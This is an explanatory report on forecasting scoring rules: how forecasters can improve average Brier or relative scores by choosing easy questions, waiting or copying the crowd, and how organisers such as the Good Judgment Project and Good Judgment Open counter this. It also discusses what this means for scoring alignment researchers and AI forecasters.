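# How forecasters improve their records by choosing what to predict, and what this means for scoring alignment researchers

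## Why an average score depends on the questions answered

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a government falls before June. Weather services issue these forecasts every day, tournaments and websites collect them from volunteers on elections, wars, epidemics and technology, and researchers now ask AI systems for them too. It is hard to show that a single forecast was wrong, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Organisers therefore collect many forecasts from each person and compute an average score once the outcomes are known. They use the averages to rank people and to decide whose opinion should count for more.

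A forecaster's average score depends on skill and on which questions the forecaster answered. Some questions are much easier to score well on than others, so forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their averages without getting better at forecasting. Meteorologists encountered this problem in the 1880s. The same problem would arise if funders scored AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, on how well they predict the results of their own experiments.

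### Brier scores, log scores and honesty

The most common measure is the Brier score, which Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while saying 50% every time always gives 0.25. Brier's own formula also adds the squared error on the event's not happening, so it runs from 0 to 2, and this report halves it to give a range of 0 to 1. On this scale, the ten rain forecasts in Brier's example score 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% each time would have scored 0.21.

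The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is zero. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. Confident errors are penalised most heavily, so a failed forecast of 99% scores −4.6 and a failed forecast of 100% scores minus infinity. MacKay recounts in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) that the mathematics department at York switched to log scores for its football prediction tournaments, and that some players put all their probability on one outcome towards the end and finished on minus infinity.

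Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. If someone believes an event has a 70% chance, then under the Brier score, where lower is better, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, saying 50% gives 0.25, and saying 100% gives 0.30. If the rule instead used the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it, saying 70% would give 0.42 and saying 100% only 0.30, so forecasters would round to certainty. Brier wanted to prevent this. Forecasters at the time could find it easier to work out what the scoring system favoured than to analyse the weather, and Brier complained of "hedging" and "playing the system".

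The guarantee holds for forecasters who want the best expected score, but a prize for first place gives them a different aim. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 who has to answer a set of questions about American politics in 2025 and rates the presidential election at even odds. The forecaster can pick one candidate and answer every related question as if that candidate had already won. The resulting score will be either very bad or excellent, with equal probability, and the forecaster is much more likely to come first than by answering honestly.

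Even without prizes, properness concerns only what a forecaster says about a question, not whether they choose to answer it. Brier's formula takes the list of occasions as given. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) formally defines properness by comparing one stated forecast with another for the same event, and does not include leaving the question blank as an option.

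### What a perfect forecaster can expect

Suppose that an event has a true probability p and that a forecaster says q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². Weighting the two and rearranging gives

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the forecaster's error, which is zero when q equals p. The second part remains even for someone who knows the true probability exactly. It is 0.25 for an event with a probability of 50%, 0.24 at 40%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0475 at 5%. The blog post *Can you cheat the Brier score?* concludes that better judgment shrinks only the first part, so a forecaster can shrink the second only by choosing different events.

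The second part is usually larger. Being ten percentage points off adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, while moving from a question at 40% to one at 5% reduces it by 0.19, about nineteen times as much. It also takes many questions to distinguish skill from luck. MacKay calculates that on questions with a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who is always ten points off still has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400.

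Switching to the log score does not stop the average from depending on the questions answered. A perfectly informed forecaster expects a log score of −0.69 on an event with a 50% chance and −0.20 on one with a 5% chance. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters maximize their expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when a perfectly informed forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the true probability. Such a function cannot be constant, so under every such rule the expected score is higher on some questions than on others, and changing the rule can only change which ones.

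The "true probability" p is an idealisation. Arguably, most events are predictable in principle, given enough skill and information, and p only describes what a well-informed person could know at the time. In practice, organisers measure a question's difficulty by the expected score of a reference forecaster, such as the crowd or a market price. Researchers can estimate p directly and subtract p(1 − p) only in a simulation. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, do this with computer-generated worlds, including cities in an open-source release of SimCity. They pause a city, give an AI system a written report on its state, and replay its future 1,000 times with different random seeds. They estimate p as the share of replays in which an event occurs, and score each forecast on (p − q)² alone, or on a logarithmic equivalent when the event is rare.

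All 24 AI models in that study overestimated the probability of rare events in the cities, with average forecasts of 5% to 30% for events whose average probability was 1.5%. A raw Brier score barely penalizes such errors. Someone who gives a 15% forecast for an event with a 1.5% probability is wrong by a factor of ten but has an expected score of 0.033, which is better than the 0.25 someone gets for correctly giving a fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads.

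### When it pays to leave a question blank

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) derives two thresholds from the formula. For example, a forecaster might have an average of 0.09 so far.

A forecaster who knows an event's true probability, p, expects a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%. The expected score is higher when p is between those values, so answering such a question worsens an average of 0.09 in expectation.

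The other threshold comes from writing 0.09 as 0.3². Any forecast between 30% and 70% is off by more than 0.3 whichever way the question turns out, so it scores worse than 0.09. A forecast of 40%, for example, scores 0.16 at best, if the event doesn't happen. Someone who honestly thinks an event is a coin toss, and says so, scores 0.25 either way.

The better a forecaster's average score, the more questions they can skip to protect it. If they know the true probabilities, no question is expected to worsen an average of 0.25, but any question with a probability between 5% and 95% is expected to worsen an average of 0.0475. Ordinary errors widen the range. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 who tends to be ten percentage points off would protect that average by skipping questions between about 9% and 91%. Skipping makes a large difference only when it is a habit. After 99 questions at an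 average of 0.09, correctly forecasting 40% on one more question raises the expected average only to 0.0915.

An example with two forecasters and twenty questions shows how much the choice of questions can affect an average score. Ten questions have a true probability of 5% and ten have a true probability of 40%. One forecaster gives the true probability on all twenty. The other answers only the easy questions, the ten at 5%, and says 15% on each.

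| | Ten questions at 5% | Ten questions at 40% | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster, all twenty | 0.0475 | 0.24 | 0.144 |
| Poorer forecaster, easy ten only | 0.0575 | no answer | 0.0575 |
| Poorer forecaster, all twenty (saying 50% on the hard ten) | 0.0575 | 0.25 | 0.154 |

The poorer forecaster beats the better one by a wide margin on a leaderboard of average scores. The better forecaster comes out ahead if we compare them only on the ten questions both answered, or if the poorer one has to answer every question.

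Real questions vary in this way too. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six AI models 3,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, four versions of Anthropic's Claude had similar averages, between 0.183 and 0.192, but their scores varied by topic. Three of the four scored between 0.123 and 0.129 on 115 weather questions, while all four scored between 0.195 and 0.208 on sports. A developer who published only the weather results would seem to have a far better forecaster than a rival who published only sports, even if both had tested the same model. It is less clear whether geopolitics questions are easier than sports questions. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, but there were only 34 geopolitics questions, and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on them.

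An average score on its own is therefore almost impossible to interpret. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* describes a podcast in which Anthony Aguirre, speaking for the forecasting site Metaculus, gave its Brier score on about 80 questions as 0.072. The host, Julia Galef, said this sounded low but that she had no frame of reference for it. A perfect forecaster would score 0.072 on average if the events in question each had a probability of about 8%, and a much worse forecaster who said 20% every time would get the same score on easier questions, where the probability was about 5%.

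One remedy is to compare each score with that of a naive forecaster on the same events. A forecaster who always quotes the local frequency of rain scores 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days, but 0.09 where it rains one day in ten. Meteorologists use skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over such a reference as a share of the improvement a perfect forecaster would make. But Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, although the gain from misreporting one's beliefs shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. Other organisers, such as the website Good Judgment Open, subtract the crowd's score on the same question. After reviewing skill scores, MacKay concludes that "there is no fair way to compare scores in different tournaments".

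### Sergeant Finley's tornadoes

The first well-known case, which did not involve cheating, dates from the spring of 1884. John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996) pooled the results in *The Finley Affair* and found that 2,708 of the 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%, were correct.

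Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who said "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%. Gilbert argued that Finley had treated forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult, even though tornadoes were very rare. Nearly all of Finley's 96.6% came from correctly forecasting no tornado. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. Another 23 tornadoes came where Finley had forecast none.

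Finley did have some skill, since guessing at random would have got about two of those 28 right. Gilbert proposed a measure that subtracts the lucky hits, and Finley scored 0.216 on it out of a possible 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another that gave 0.523. A Brier score, where lower is better, would not have revealed the problem by itself. If each forecast is treated as 0% or 100%, Finley's score is 0.034, which looks good, but forecasting "no tornado" every time scores 0.018.

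### Three ways to get easier questions

Finley forecast for every district, so he could not choose which questions to answer. Forecasters who can choose have three ways to lower p(1 − p) without improving their judgement.

The simplest way to improve an average score is to answer the near-certain questions and skip the rest. People who write the questions can also improve scores by choosing near-certain ones. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* describes a hypothetical rival site that copies Metaculus's questions but changes the dates. Metaculus was asking whether SpaceX would land people on Mars before 2030. The rival asks whether it will happen before 2020, and can expect a better score from equally skilled forecasters.

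Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing when to answer. A candidate may have a 60% chance of winning a month before the vote and a 97% chance once officials have counted most of the ballots. A perfect forecaster would expect a Brier score of 0.24 by answering a month ahead, but 0.03 by waiting until most of the ballots were counted.

The last way to improve an average score is to choose the work that the questions are about. People who forecast their own projects can do this, such as a funder who checks whether the grants it rated at 80% succeed about 80% of the time, or a scientist who predicts the result of an experiment. A researcher who repeats a known result with a small change can forecast a 95% chance of success and expect a score of 0.0475. One who tries an idea with a 40% chance of working expects 0.24, even if they know the odds exactly. Unlike the other methods, this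 one can keep research from being done. An election takes place even if a forecaster skips the question about it, but if a researcher avoids an uncertain experiment for the sake of a score, nobody may run it.

Forecasters can improve their averages this way without planning to. Lagerros (2019), in *Unconscious Economics*, argues that incentives work through conscious motives, unconscious reinforcement and selection, and suspects that the last two matter more. Sempere and Lawsen apply the argument to forecasting. Some people will work out the thresholds and skip questions on purpose. Others will notice that their scores improve after certain kinds of question and drift towards them, treating the score as accurate feedback on their ability. Still others have always liked near-certain questions and will rise to the top of a leaderboard without changing their behaviour. Appeals to good conduct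 might restrain the first group, but would do little about the other two, who believe, with some reason, that they are just doing what works.

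## The Good Judgment Project: which questions volunteers chose

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored four forecasting tournaments among five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, won every year. Its leaders recount the results in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). Thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

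Each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. At the end of each season, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that the project selected them by rank alone, based on Brier scores or, for volunteers who traded in prediction markets, on earnings. The superforecasters stayed highly accurate in later years, whereas people who had just been lucky would have fallen back towards the average. But volunteers were free to choose which questions they answered, so those who consistently chose easy ones could also have kept scoring well.

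Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 volunteers over the project's first two years, when IARPA released 199 questions. One was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. Volunteers attempted 121 questions on average, and had to answer at least 25 in a season to be paid $150, later $250. The payment did not depend on accuracy, but accurate forecasters earned a place on a leaderboard. The project used Brier's original 0 to 2 scale. Halved to a 0 to 1 scale, the volunteers' average score was 0.15, against 0.265 for someone who rated every possible answer as equally likely.

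### What it cost to skip a question

The scoring removed most of the reward for avoiding hard questions. When a volunteer left a question blank, the project filled in, or imputed, the average Brier score of the other people in the same experimental group.

Suppose the others average 0.30 on a hard question and 0.05 on an easy one. A volunteer who expects to score 0.26 on the hard question should answer it, because skipping it would put 0.30 on their record. If they expect to score 0.06 on the easy question, they should skip it and receive 0.05, even though 0.06 is a far better score than 0.26. The unavoidable part of the expected score, p(1 − p), is the same for everyone, so the choice depends only on whether the volunteer's own error is smaller than the others' average error.

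Imputation also made it hard to reach the top 2% by answering only a few questions. In a season of 100 questions, someone who beats the group by 0.08 on each of 25 questions and skips the rest finishes 0.02 ahead on average, while someone who beats it by only 0.04 on all 100 finishes 0.04 ahead.

*An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) describes the volunteers' goal differently, as minimising their average Brier score across the events they chose to forecast. If that were the whole rule, volunteers could have improved their scores by avoiding hard questions. Mellers and Tetlock are co-authors of both papers, and the 2015 paper explains the scoring in more detail, so its account is probably the right one. Some volunteers may still have believed the simpler version.

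### What the studies show about the choices

Bo and colleagues write that "one can safely assume" that forecasters choose questions strategically, but they do not measure it. They expect people to favour subjects they know and events that look easy, which would usually make forecasters seem more expert than they are. The volunteers had room to choose, since over three years more than 4,300 people left blank almost two-thirds of the forecasts they could have made. But the paper's main analysis covers 241 people who answered nearly all of 157 questions, so it contains few choices to study.

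*A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) examined which questions volunteers chose to answer. The study took a statistical model that estimates ability from people's forecasts and added data on these choices. Good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones, and the added data improved the model's estimates of ability.

This finding concerns how many questions people answered. People can answer many questions and still skip the hardest, or answer few because they are busy. The imputation rule might have produced the pattern, since it gave good forecasters a reason to answer more questions and poor ones a reason to answer fewer. Mellers and colleagues found no significant relation between accuracy and the number of questions attempted, but they had excluded everyone who made fewer than 30 predictions or took part in only one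 of the two years, which removed many of the least active people.

Neither Bo's paper nor Merkle's shows that volunteers deliberately avoided hard questions. To show that, researchers would have to compare the questions each volunteer answered with those they skipped, and find evidence of motive, such as volunteers choosing different questions after the scoring changed.

Mellers and colleagues corrected for easy choices anyway. They standardised the scores by subtracting the average score on each question and dividing by the standard deviation. Once 25 questions had closed, they picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on this measure, who had attempted about 15 questions each. Over the other 174 questions, the two groups still differed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. That gap is hard to explain by a preference for easy questions, because the measure compares people who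 answered the same question.

### Comparing people who answered different questions

Standardising works less well when different kinds of people choose different questions. If mostly strong forecasters answer a question about Iraqi coalition politics, it takes more skill to get an average score on it than on a question that everyone answers. Item response models address this by estimating each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. Psychologists developed them for school tests in which pupils answer different but overlapping sets of questions.

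Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2016), in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, begin with the simplest version, the Rasch model, which treats each answer as right or wrong. If P is a person's chance of being right, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty.

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above.

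Other versions add discrimination, a number that multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. Suppose one person's ability is half a unit above a question's difficulty and another's is half a unit below. If the discrimination is 3, their chances of being right are 82% and 18%, so their answers are strong evidence of who is better. If it is 0.3, the chances are 54% and 46%, too close for the answers to help much. In the tournament data, questions with surprising outcomes tended to have lower discrimination.

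Two people with no question in common can then be compared through someone who overlaps with both. Suppose Ana answers only questions about Europe and gets 73% right, while Ben answers only questions about Asia and also gets 73% right. Carla answers both sets, and gets 88% right on Europe and 50% on Asia. Her results imply that the Asian questions are two units harder. Ana is one unit below Carla on the European questions and Ben is one unit above Carla on the Asian ones, so Ben is two units better than Ana, although their raw scores are identical.

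The calculation assumes each person has a single level of ability. If Carla knows more about Europe than Asia, the Asian questions look harder than they are, and Ben gets too much credit. Using hundreds of people evens out individual specialities, but not a speciality that most of the linking people share.

It also needs people like Carla. Merkle and colleagues explain that each person's questions must, roughly speaking, overlap with other people's, and suggest starting newcomers on practice questions that everyone has answered. Bo and colleagues give the example of financial analysts who cover either car makers or telecommunications firms. If nobody covered both, the data could not show whether telecommunications earnings are harder to predict or the analysts who cover them are worse. A model could still rank all the analysts by assuming that the two groups are equally able on average, but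 the ranking would depend on that assumption.

Self-selection is also a problem for the standard models, which treat unanswered questions as missing at random. Merkle and colleagues warn that this assumption may be false if good forecasters can choose easy questions. They avoided this problem by using 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 questions. Bo and colleagues tested their own model on 300 simulated forecasters and deleted up to 80% of the answers. With 80% deleted, the estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ones when the deletions were random, and 0.85 when they depended on the forecaster's expertise. This suggests that the model still works well when weak and strong forecasters answer different numbers of questions, but the simulation did not test what happens when people skip questions because they are hard.

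### Whether adjusted estimates predict later accuracy

Tournament forecasts are probabilities, so the 2016 model uses a rescaled version of the probability that each person gave to what happened. It also allows for questions becoming easier as their closing dates approach. To test the model, Merkle and colleagues deleted 30% of the forecasts at random and predicted them from the rest. The full model explained about 43% of the variation in the deleted forecasts. A model that used only the question explained around 15%, and one that used only the forecaster about 5%, so the question was the more useful predictor even among these committed volunteers.

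Organisers also want to know whether an estimate of someone's ability will hold up on new questions. Merkle and colleagues estimated the abilities of a small group in three ways, using ten forecasts from each member, and repeated the estimates on 66 later forecasts. Bo and colleagues used three years of data to predict the Brier scores of 130 people in the fourth year. Their model sorts forecasts into six levels, from 0% to 100%, and estimates expertise from a person's Brier scores, giving more weight to questions that better separate strong forecasters from weak ones.

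| Measure of ability | Correlation with the same measure on later forecasts | Share of variation in fourth-year Brier scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Brier score | 0.48 | 37% |
| Standardised Brier score | 0.59 | not tested |
| Merkle and colleagues' model | 0.73 | 7% |
| Bo and colleagues' model | not tested | 39% |

The 2016 model looks best in one column and worst in the other because the two tests have different targets. In the first, each measure predicts its own later value, so a high correlation shows that the measure is stable. Some of the 2016 model's stability might come from a consistent habit of making bold forecasts, since the model rewards confident successes and only lightly penalises confident failures. The Brier score penalises those failures heavily, and Merkle and colleagues' estimates were much more closely related to people's median Brier scores than to their average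 scores.

Bo and colleagues' model beat the raw Brier score by only two percentage points, perhaps partly because the people in their sample had answered nearly all of the questions in the earlier years. Their raw averages were therefore based on much the same questions, which left little for a difficulty adjustment to correct. The advantage could be larger among people who pick a few questions each, but this comparison cannot show that. The model did separate superforecasters from the other volunteers more clearly than raw scores did, even though the project had used Brier scores to select the superforecasters.

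An organiser who wanted to replace the leaderboard with such a model would also have to consider whether it encourages honest forecasts. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that their ability estimate is not a proper score. Bo and colleagues built theirs around the Brier score partly so that it would match the scoring rule the volunteers had been told about.

### Tetlock's advice to choose questions where effort pays

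In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and the journalist Dan Gardner advise forecasters to triage questions. They recommend spending little time on questions that a simple rule of thumb can answer, or on questions so unpredictable that nobody can do better than a rough guess. They recommend concentrating on those in between, where hard work is most likely to improve the forecast.

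Critics object that this teaches superforecasters to avoid hard questions and then gets credit for the resulting scores. The usual reply is that superforecasters look for questions on which they have an advantage over other forecasters, perhaps because they know more or because few others have looked closely. Time is limited, and an hour of work does more good on a question that research can help answer than on one it can't.

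The reply is convincing under imputation. A volunteer who skips a hopeless question gets the group's average score, which will be about as bad as their own would have been, so skipping saves time without improving anyone's rank. The objection is much stronger under a plain average, where skipping the same question avoids an expected score of about 0.25. Even then, triage differs from trying to get a good average, because someone who cares only about the average should answer every near-certain question available, and Tetlock advises spending little time on those.

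Triage is sensible for forecasters but can be inconvenient for whoever needs the forecasts. If a government badly wants an estimate on a question that most forecasters consider hopeless, triage will leave it with few answers or careless ones. But which questions a person skips may also be informative. Atanasov and Himmelstein list how often a person skips impossible questions, meaning questions that have no correct answer, as a possible sign of skill.

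Another worry is about firms that sell forecasts, such as Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. It has advised the World Economic Forum and the US State Department's Foreign Service Institute, according to *Asking Better Questions* (2023). A firm like this could build its reputation on questions that look harder than they are. In November 2011, during the Syrian uprising, the tournament asked whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president at the end of January. The question sounds difficult, but rulers usually stay in power over any given twelve weeks, and Assad did. Of the 157 questions in Bo and colleagues' main analysis, 120 ended with the status quo intact, so a person who always predicted no change would have been right about three-quarters of the time.

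The project could not have inflated its tournament results in this way, because IARPA chose the questions. A firm has less opportunity to do so when its clients set the questions, though it may still decide which forecasts to publicise. Clients can protect themselves by asking how a forecaster who always predicted no change would have scored on the same questions, much as Gilbert did with Finley's tornado forecasts.

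## Good Judgment Open: scoring against the crowd, and the gain from waiting

The company Good Judgment also runs a public site, Good Judgment Open, where users choose which questions to answer. According to Sempere and Lawsen, users who make more than 100 predictions and finish in the top 2% can become superforecasters, so users have a reason to seek a high rank. The software company Cultivate Labs builds the platform. It also built one for a programme, now closed, that was called CSET-Foretell at Georgetown University, then INFER at the University of Maryland, and finally the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

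These sites use an "accuracy score", which compares each forecaster with the other people who had a forecast on the same question on the same day. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, give the formula, which amounts to

accuracy score = (forecaster's average daily Brier score − crowd's average median Brier score) × coverage.

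Coverage is the share of the question's days on which the forecaster had a prediction in place, and both averages include only those days. A prediction stays in place until the forecaster replaces it. The crowd's median is the middle Brier score among all forecasters that day. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the median, and zero means they matched it.

Suppose a question is open for 100 days. A forecaster joins on day 41 and has an average score of 0.10 over the remaining 60 days, while the median is 0.15. The accuracy score is (0.10 − 0.15) × 0.6 = −0.03. The forecaster would get the same result by beating the median by 0.05 on 60 days and matching it on the other 40, so the formula in effect treats a missed day as if the forecaster had matched the median.

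Subtracting the crowd's score removes most of the gain from easy questions, because the unavoidable part of both scores, p(1 − p), cancels. This leaves the forecaster's squared error minus the median forecaster's, with error measured from the true probability p. A forecaster who is five percentage points off when the median forecaster is fifteen off has an expected score of 0.0025 − 0.0225 = −0.02, whether the event's probability is 5% or 40%.

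### Choosing questions the crowd gets wrong

Forecasters can still gain by being selective if a site ranks them by their average relative score. Someone who usually beats the crowd by 0.02 can expect to lower their average by answering a question on which they expect to beat it by only 0.01. The ranking therefore rewards forecasters for seeking out questions on which the crowd is badly wrong and skipping the rest.

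Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, defended relative scoring in a reply to *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (Sempere, 2020). He argued that it leads people to questions where they think they can improve the crowd's forecast, "which is exactly what we want". Organisers also don't need to make everyone answer every question, because a person who skips one gets the equivalent of the median score.

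Sempere answered with the example of a question on whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. Suppose the crowd says 3% and a forecaster correctly believes that the chance is almost zero. Correcting the crowd improves on its score by only 0.0009 (0.03²). If the forecaster had beaten the crowd by an average of 0.02 on twenty other questions, adding this one would lower that average to 0.0191. But the difference between 3% and almost zero matters a great deal when the event is the collapse of a huge dam.

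Ranking people by the sum of their relative scores removes the penalty, because answering any question on which they expect to beat the crowd should improve their total. CSET-Foretell used a sum, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes leaderboards that use a cumulative relative score. The Good Judgment Project's imputation had much the same effect, because filling in the blanks and averaging over all the questions ranks people in the same order as adding up their relative scores.

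Even when scores are summed, a forecaster with limited time should still choose a closer question over the dam question. Moving from a crowd forecast of 50% to a correct 60% earns an expected 0.01, about eleven times as much as correcting the 3% on the dam question. Sempere mentions experiments on another platform, Foretold, that multiplied the scores on important questions so that small corrections would be worth making.

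A sum also rewards people who have time to answer more questions. A forecaster who beats the crowd by 0.005 on each of 200 questions finishes with −1.0, ahead of one who beats it by 0.04 on each of 20 questions and finishes with −0.8, though the second would probably be the better person to ask about any particular question.

Roesch conceded that the incentives were imperfect in cases like the dam, but said that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem. That is a good reason for a site to prefer a sum if its main product is the crowd's forecast, but a weaker one if it also uses the scores to pick out talented individuals.

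Unlike a plain Brier score, relative scoring gives forecasters a reason to withhold evidence that the crowd is wrong, because publishing it helps the others catch up. Roesch agreed that they had this incentive, but pointed out that their probabilities remained visible, so they could not mislead others in writing without contradicting their own forecasts.

### When copying the crowd beats leaving a blank

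Sempere and Lawsen prove that under one form of relative scoring, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should still answer it by copying the crowd's forecast, which is the average of the other forecasters' probabilities. The relative score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the average Brier score of the others.

If three forecasters say 10%, 20% and 60%, their average forecast is 30%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.537, while a person who copied the 30% gets 0.49. If it doesn't happen, the three average 0.137 and the copier gets 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the copier beats the average score by 0.047 either way. This gain always equals the variance of the others' forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, so it is zero only when everyone agrees. If a leaderboard adds up these gains across questions, a person can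 climb it by copying the average forecast on every question.

Copying the crowd's average to collect small gains can make the crowd's forecast worse. People who do this are unlikely to come back and update when news arrives, and their old forecasts keep the average near its old value even as better-informed people update theirs.

Roesch had said that copying was pointless, because it gave the same result as not forecasting. The two positions are compatible, because Cultivate subtracts the median score rather than the average. On a yes-or-no question, the person with the middle forecast also has the middle Brier score, whatever the outcome. Copying the median forecast therefore scores zero, apart from a small difference when the number of forecasters is even.

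A forecaster might still gain by copying the crowd's average instead of its median. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) says that its crowd forecast would at first be a simple average. In the example, the average is 30% and the median is 20%, so copying the average scores better than leaving the question blank if the event's true probability is above 25%, and worse if it is below. A forecaster would need to know something about the question to tell whether the probability is above or below 25%.

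The median also gives some protection against another trick that Sempere and Lawsen describe, in which a forecaster makes terrible forecasts from puppet accounts. One absurd forecast can noticeably worsen an average score, but it moves the median only to a neighbouring forecaster's score.

### The gain from waiting

Most tournament research uses a version of the Brier score in which a person's average starts on the day of their first forecast, so someone who waits for news is not scored on the difficult early days. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 earlier studies of forecasting ability, 19 of which used this version.

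The accuracy score reduces the gain from waiting in two ways. It compares late forecasts with the crowd's late forecasts, which are also easier to make, and it multiplies the result by coverage. A person who beats the crowd by 0.05 every day scores −0.05 by answering from the start, but only −0.025 by waiting until halfway through. Metaculus had a similar aim when it announced a *New scoring system* (2016) that rewarded early predictions.

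Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann illustrate a remaining problem with an example in which four people forecast an event over two days, and the event happens on the third. Two people say 75% and two say 25%, and one person in each pair waits until the second day to forecast. The table converts the forecasters' scores from the 0 to 2 scale and adds their scores under the Quality Score, which the three researchers propose.

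| Forecaster | Day 1 | Day 2 | Plain Brier score | Accuracy score | Quality Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and right | 75% | 75% | 0.063 | −0.250 | 0.063 |
| Late and right | none | 75% | 0.063 | −0.125 | 0.451 |
| Early and wrong | 25% | 25% | 0.563 | 0.250 | 0.563 |
| Late and wrong | none | 25% | 0.563 | 0.125 | 0.744 |

The plain Brier score ignores timing. The accuracy score correctly ranks the early right forecast above the late one, but it also penalizes the late wrong forecast less than the early one. The late forecaster had more information and made the same mistake, yet gets half the penalty because the wrong forecast was in place for only half the time.

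The Quality Score weights each day in proportion to the square root of its number, so later days count more, and it treats a missing day as the worst possible forecast, with a Brier score of 1. This produces the order that the note recommends, but treating silence as badly as being certain and wrong is hard to justify. Someone who knows nothing can say 50% on the first day and get 0.25 instead of 1, so the rule would fill a site with uninformed forecasts. Whether the early wrong forecast was better than silence is also debatable, since a reader could have acted on it.

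### Filling in the missing days

Three of the 22 earlier studies used a "mean daily Brier score", which fills in the group's average score on days before a person's first forecast. This keeps people from leaving the hard days out of their score, but according to the 2025 paper, they can still improve their score by waiting. The group's average tends to improve as the question gets easier, and a person who hasn't made a forecast yet gets that improvement too. They can start forecasting once they know more than the average forecaster.

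The accuracy score has the same weakness, since counting a missing day as zero is equivalent to filling in the median. Under both scores, anyone who expects to do worse than the others that day does best by not forecasting. This may be fine for the crowd's forecast, which loses only some below-average opinions, but it makes the scores less useful for comparing people. Someone who would have been badly wrong for two months gets the same score for that period as someone who would have been average.

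The paper proposes a time-weighted Brier score instead:

time-weighted score = sum of (weight × Brier score) over all days ÷ sum of the weights.

The weights rise over time. In the linear version, which the paper recommends as the default, day 1 has a weight of 1, day 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so the second half of a 100-day question carries about 75% of the weight. A missing day on a yes-or-no question counts as 0.25, the score for saying 50%, so a forecaster should start as soon as they can do better than chance.

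To compare the rules, suppose a forecaster would average 0.16 over the first 50 days of a 100-day question and 0.04 over the last 50. The rest of the group has an average and median score of 0.15 in the first half and 0.06 in the second. Lower is better in every row.

| Scoring rule | Answering from day 1 | Waiting until day 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Brier score | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| Group average filled in | 0.100 | 0.095 |
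| Accuracy score | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| 0.25 filled in, all days equal | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| Linear time-weighted score | 0.070 | 0.093 |

Waiting improves the forecaster's score under the first three rules but not under the last two. The main reason for the difference is the score of 0.25 for missing days. The rising weights reduce the penalty for delay, because they give less weight to the days that the forecaster misses. In this example, waiting worsens the score by 0.045 when all days count equally and by 0.023 under the linear weights.

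The authors want rising weights for a different reason. They argue that if a question gets easier over time, someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at the start, while someone who is wrong early and right late has learned from the news. They acknowledge that early forecasts may matter more to someone making a decision, but reply that lucky forecasts will not help that person consistently. In the four-person example, the time-weighted score is 0.458 for the person who was late and wrong and 0.563 for the one who was early and wrong, which is the order that the earlier note had criticised.

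### What changed in the tournament results

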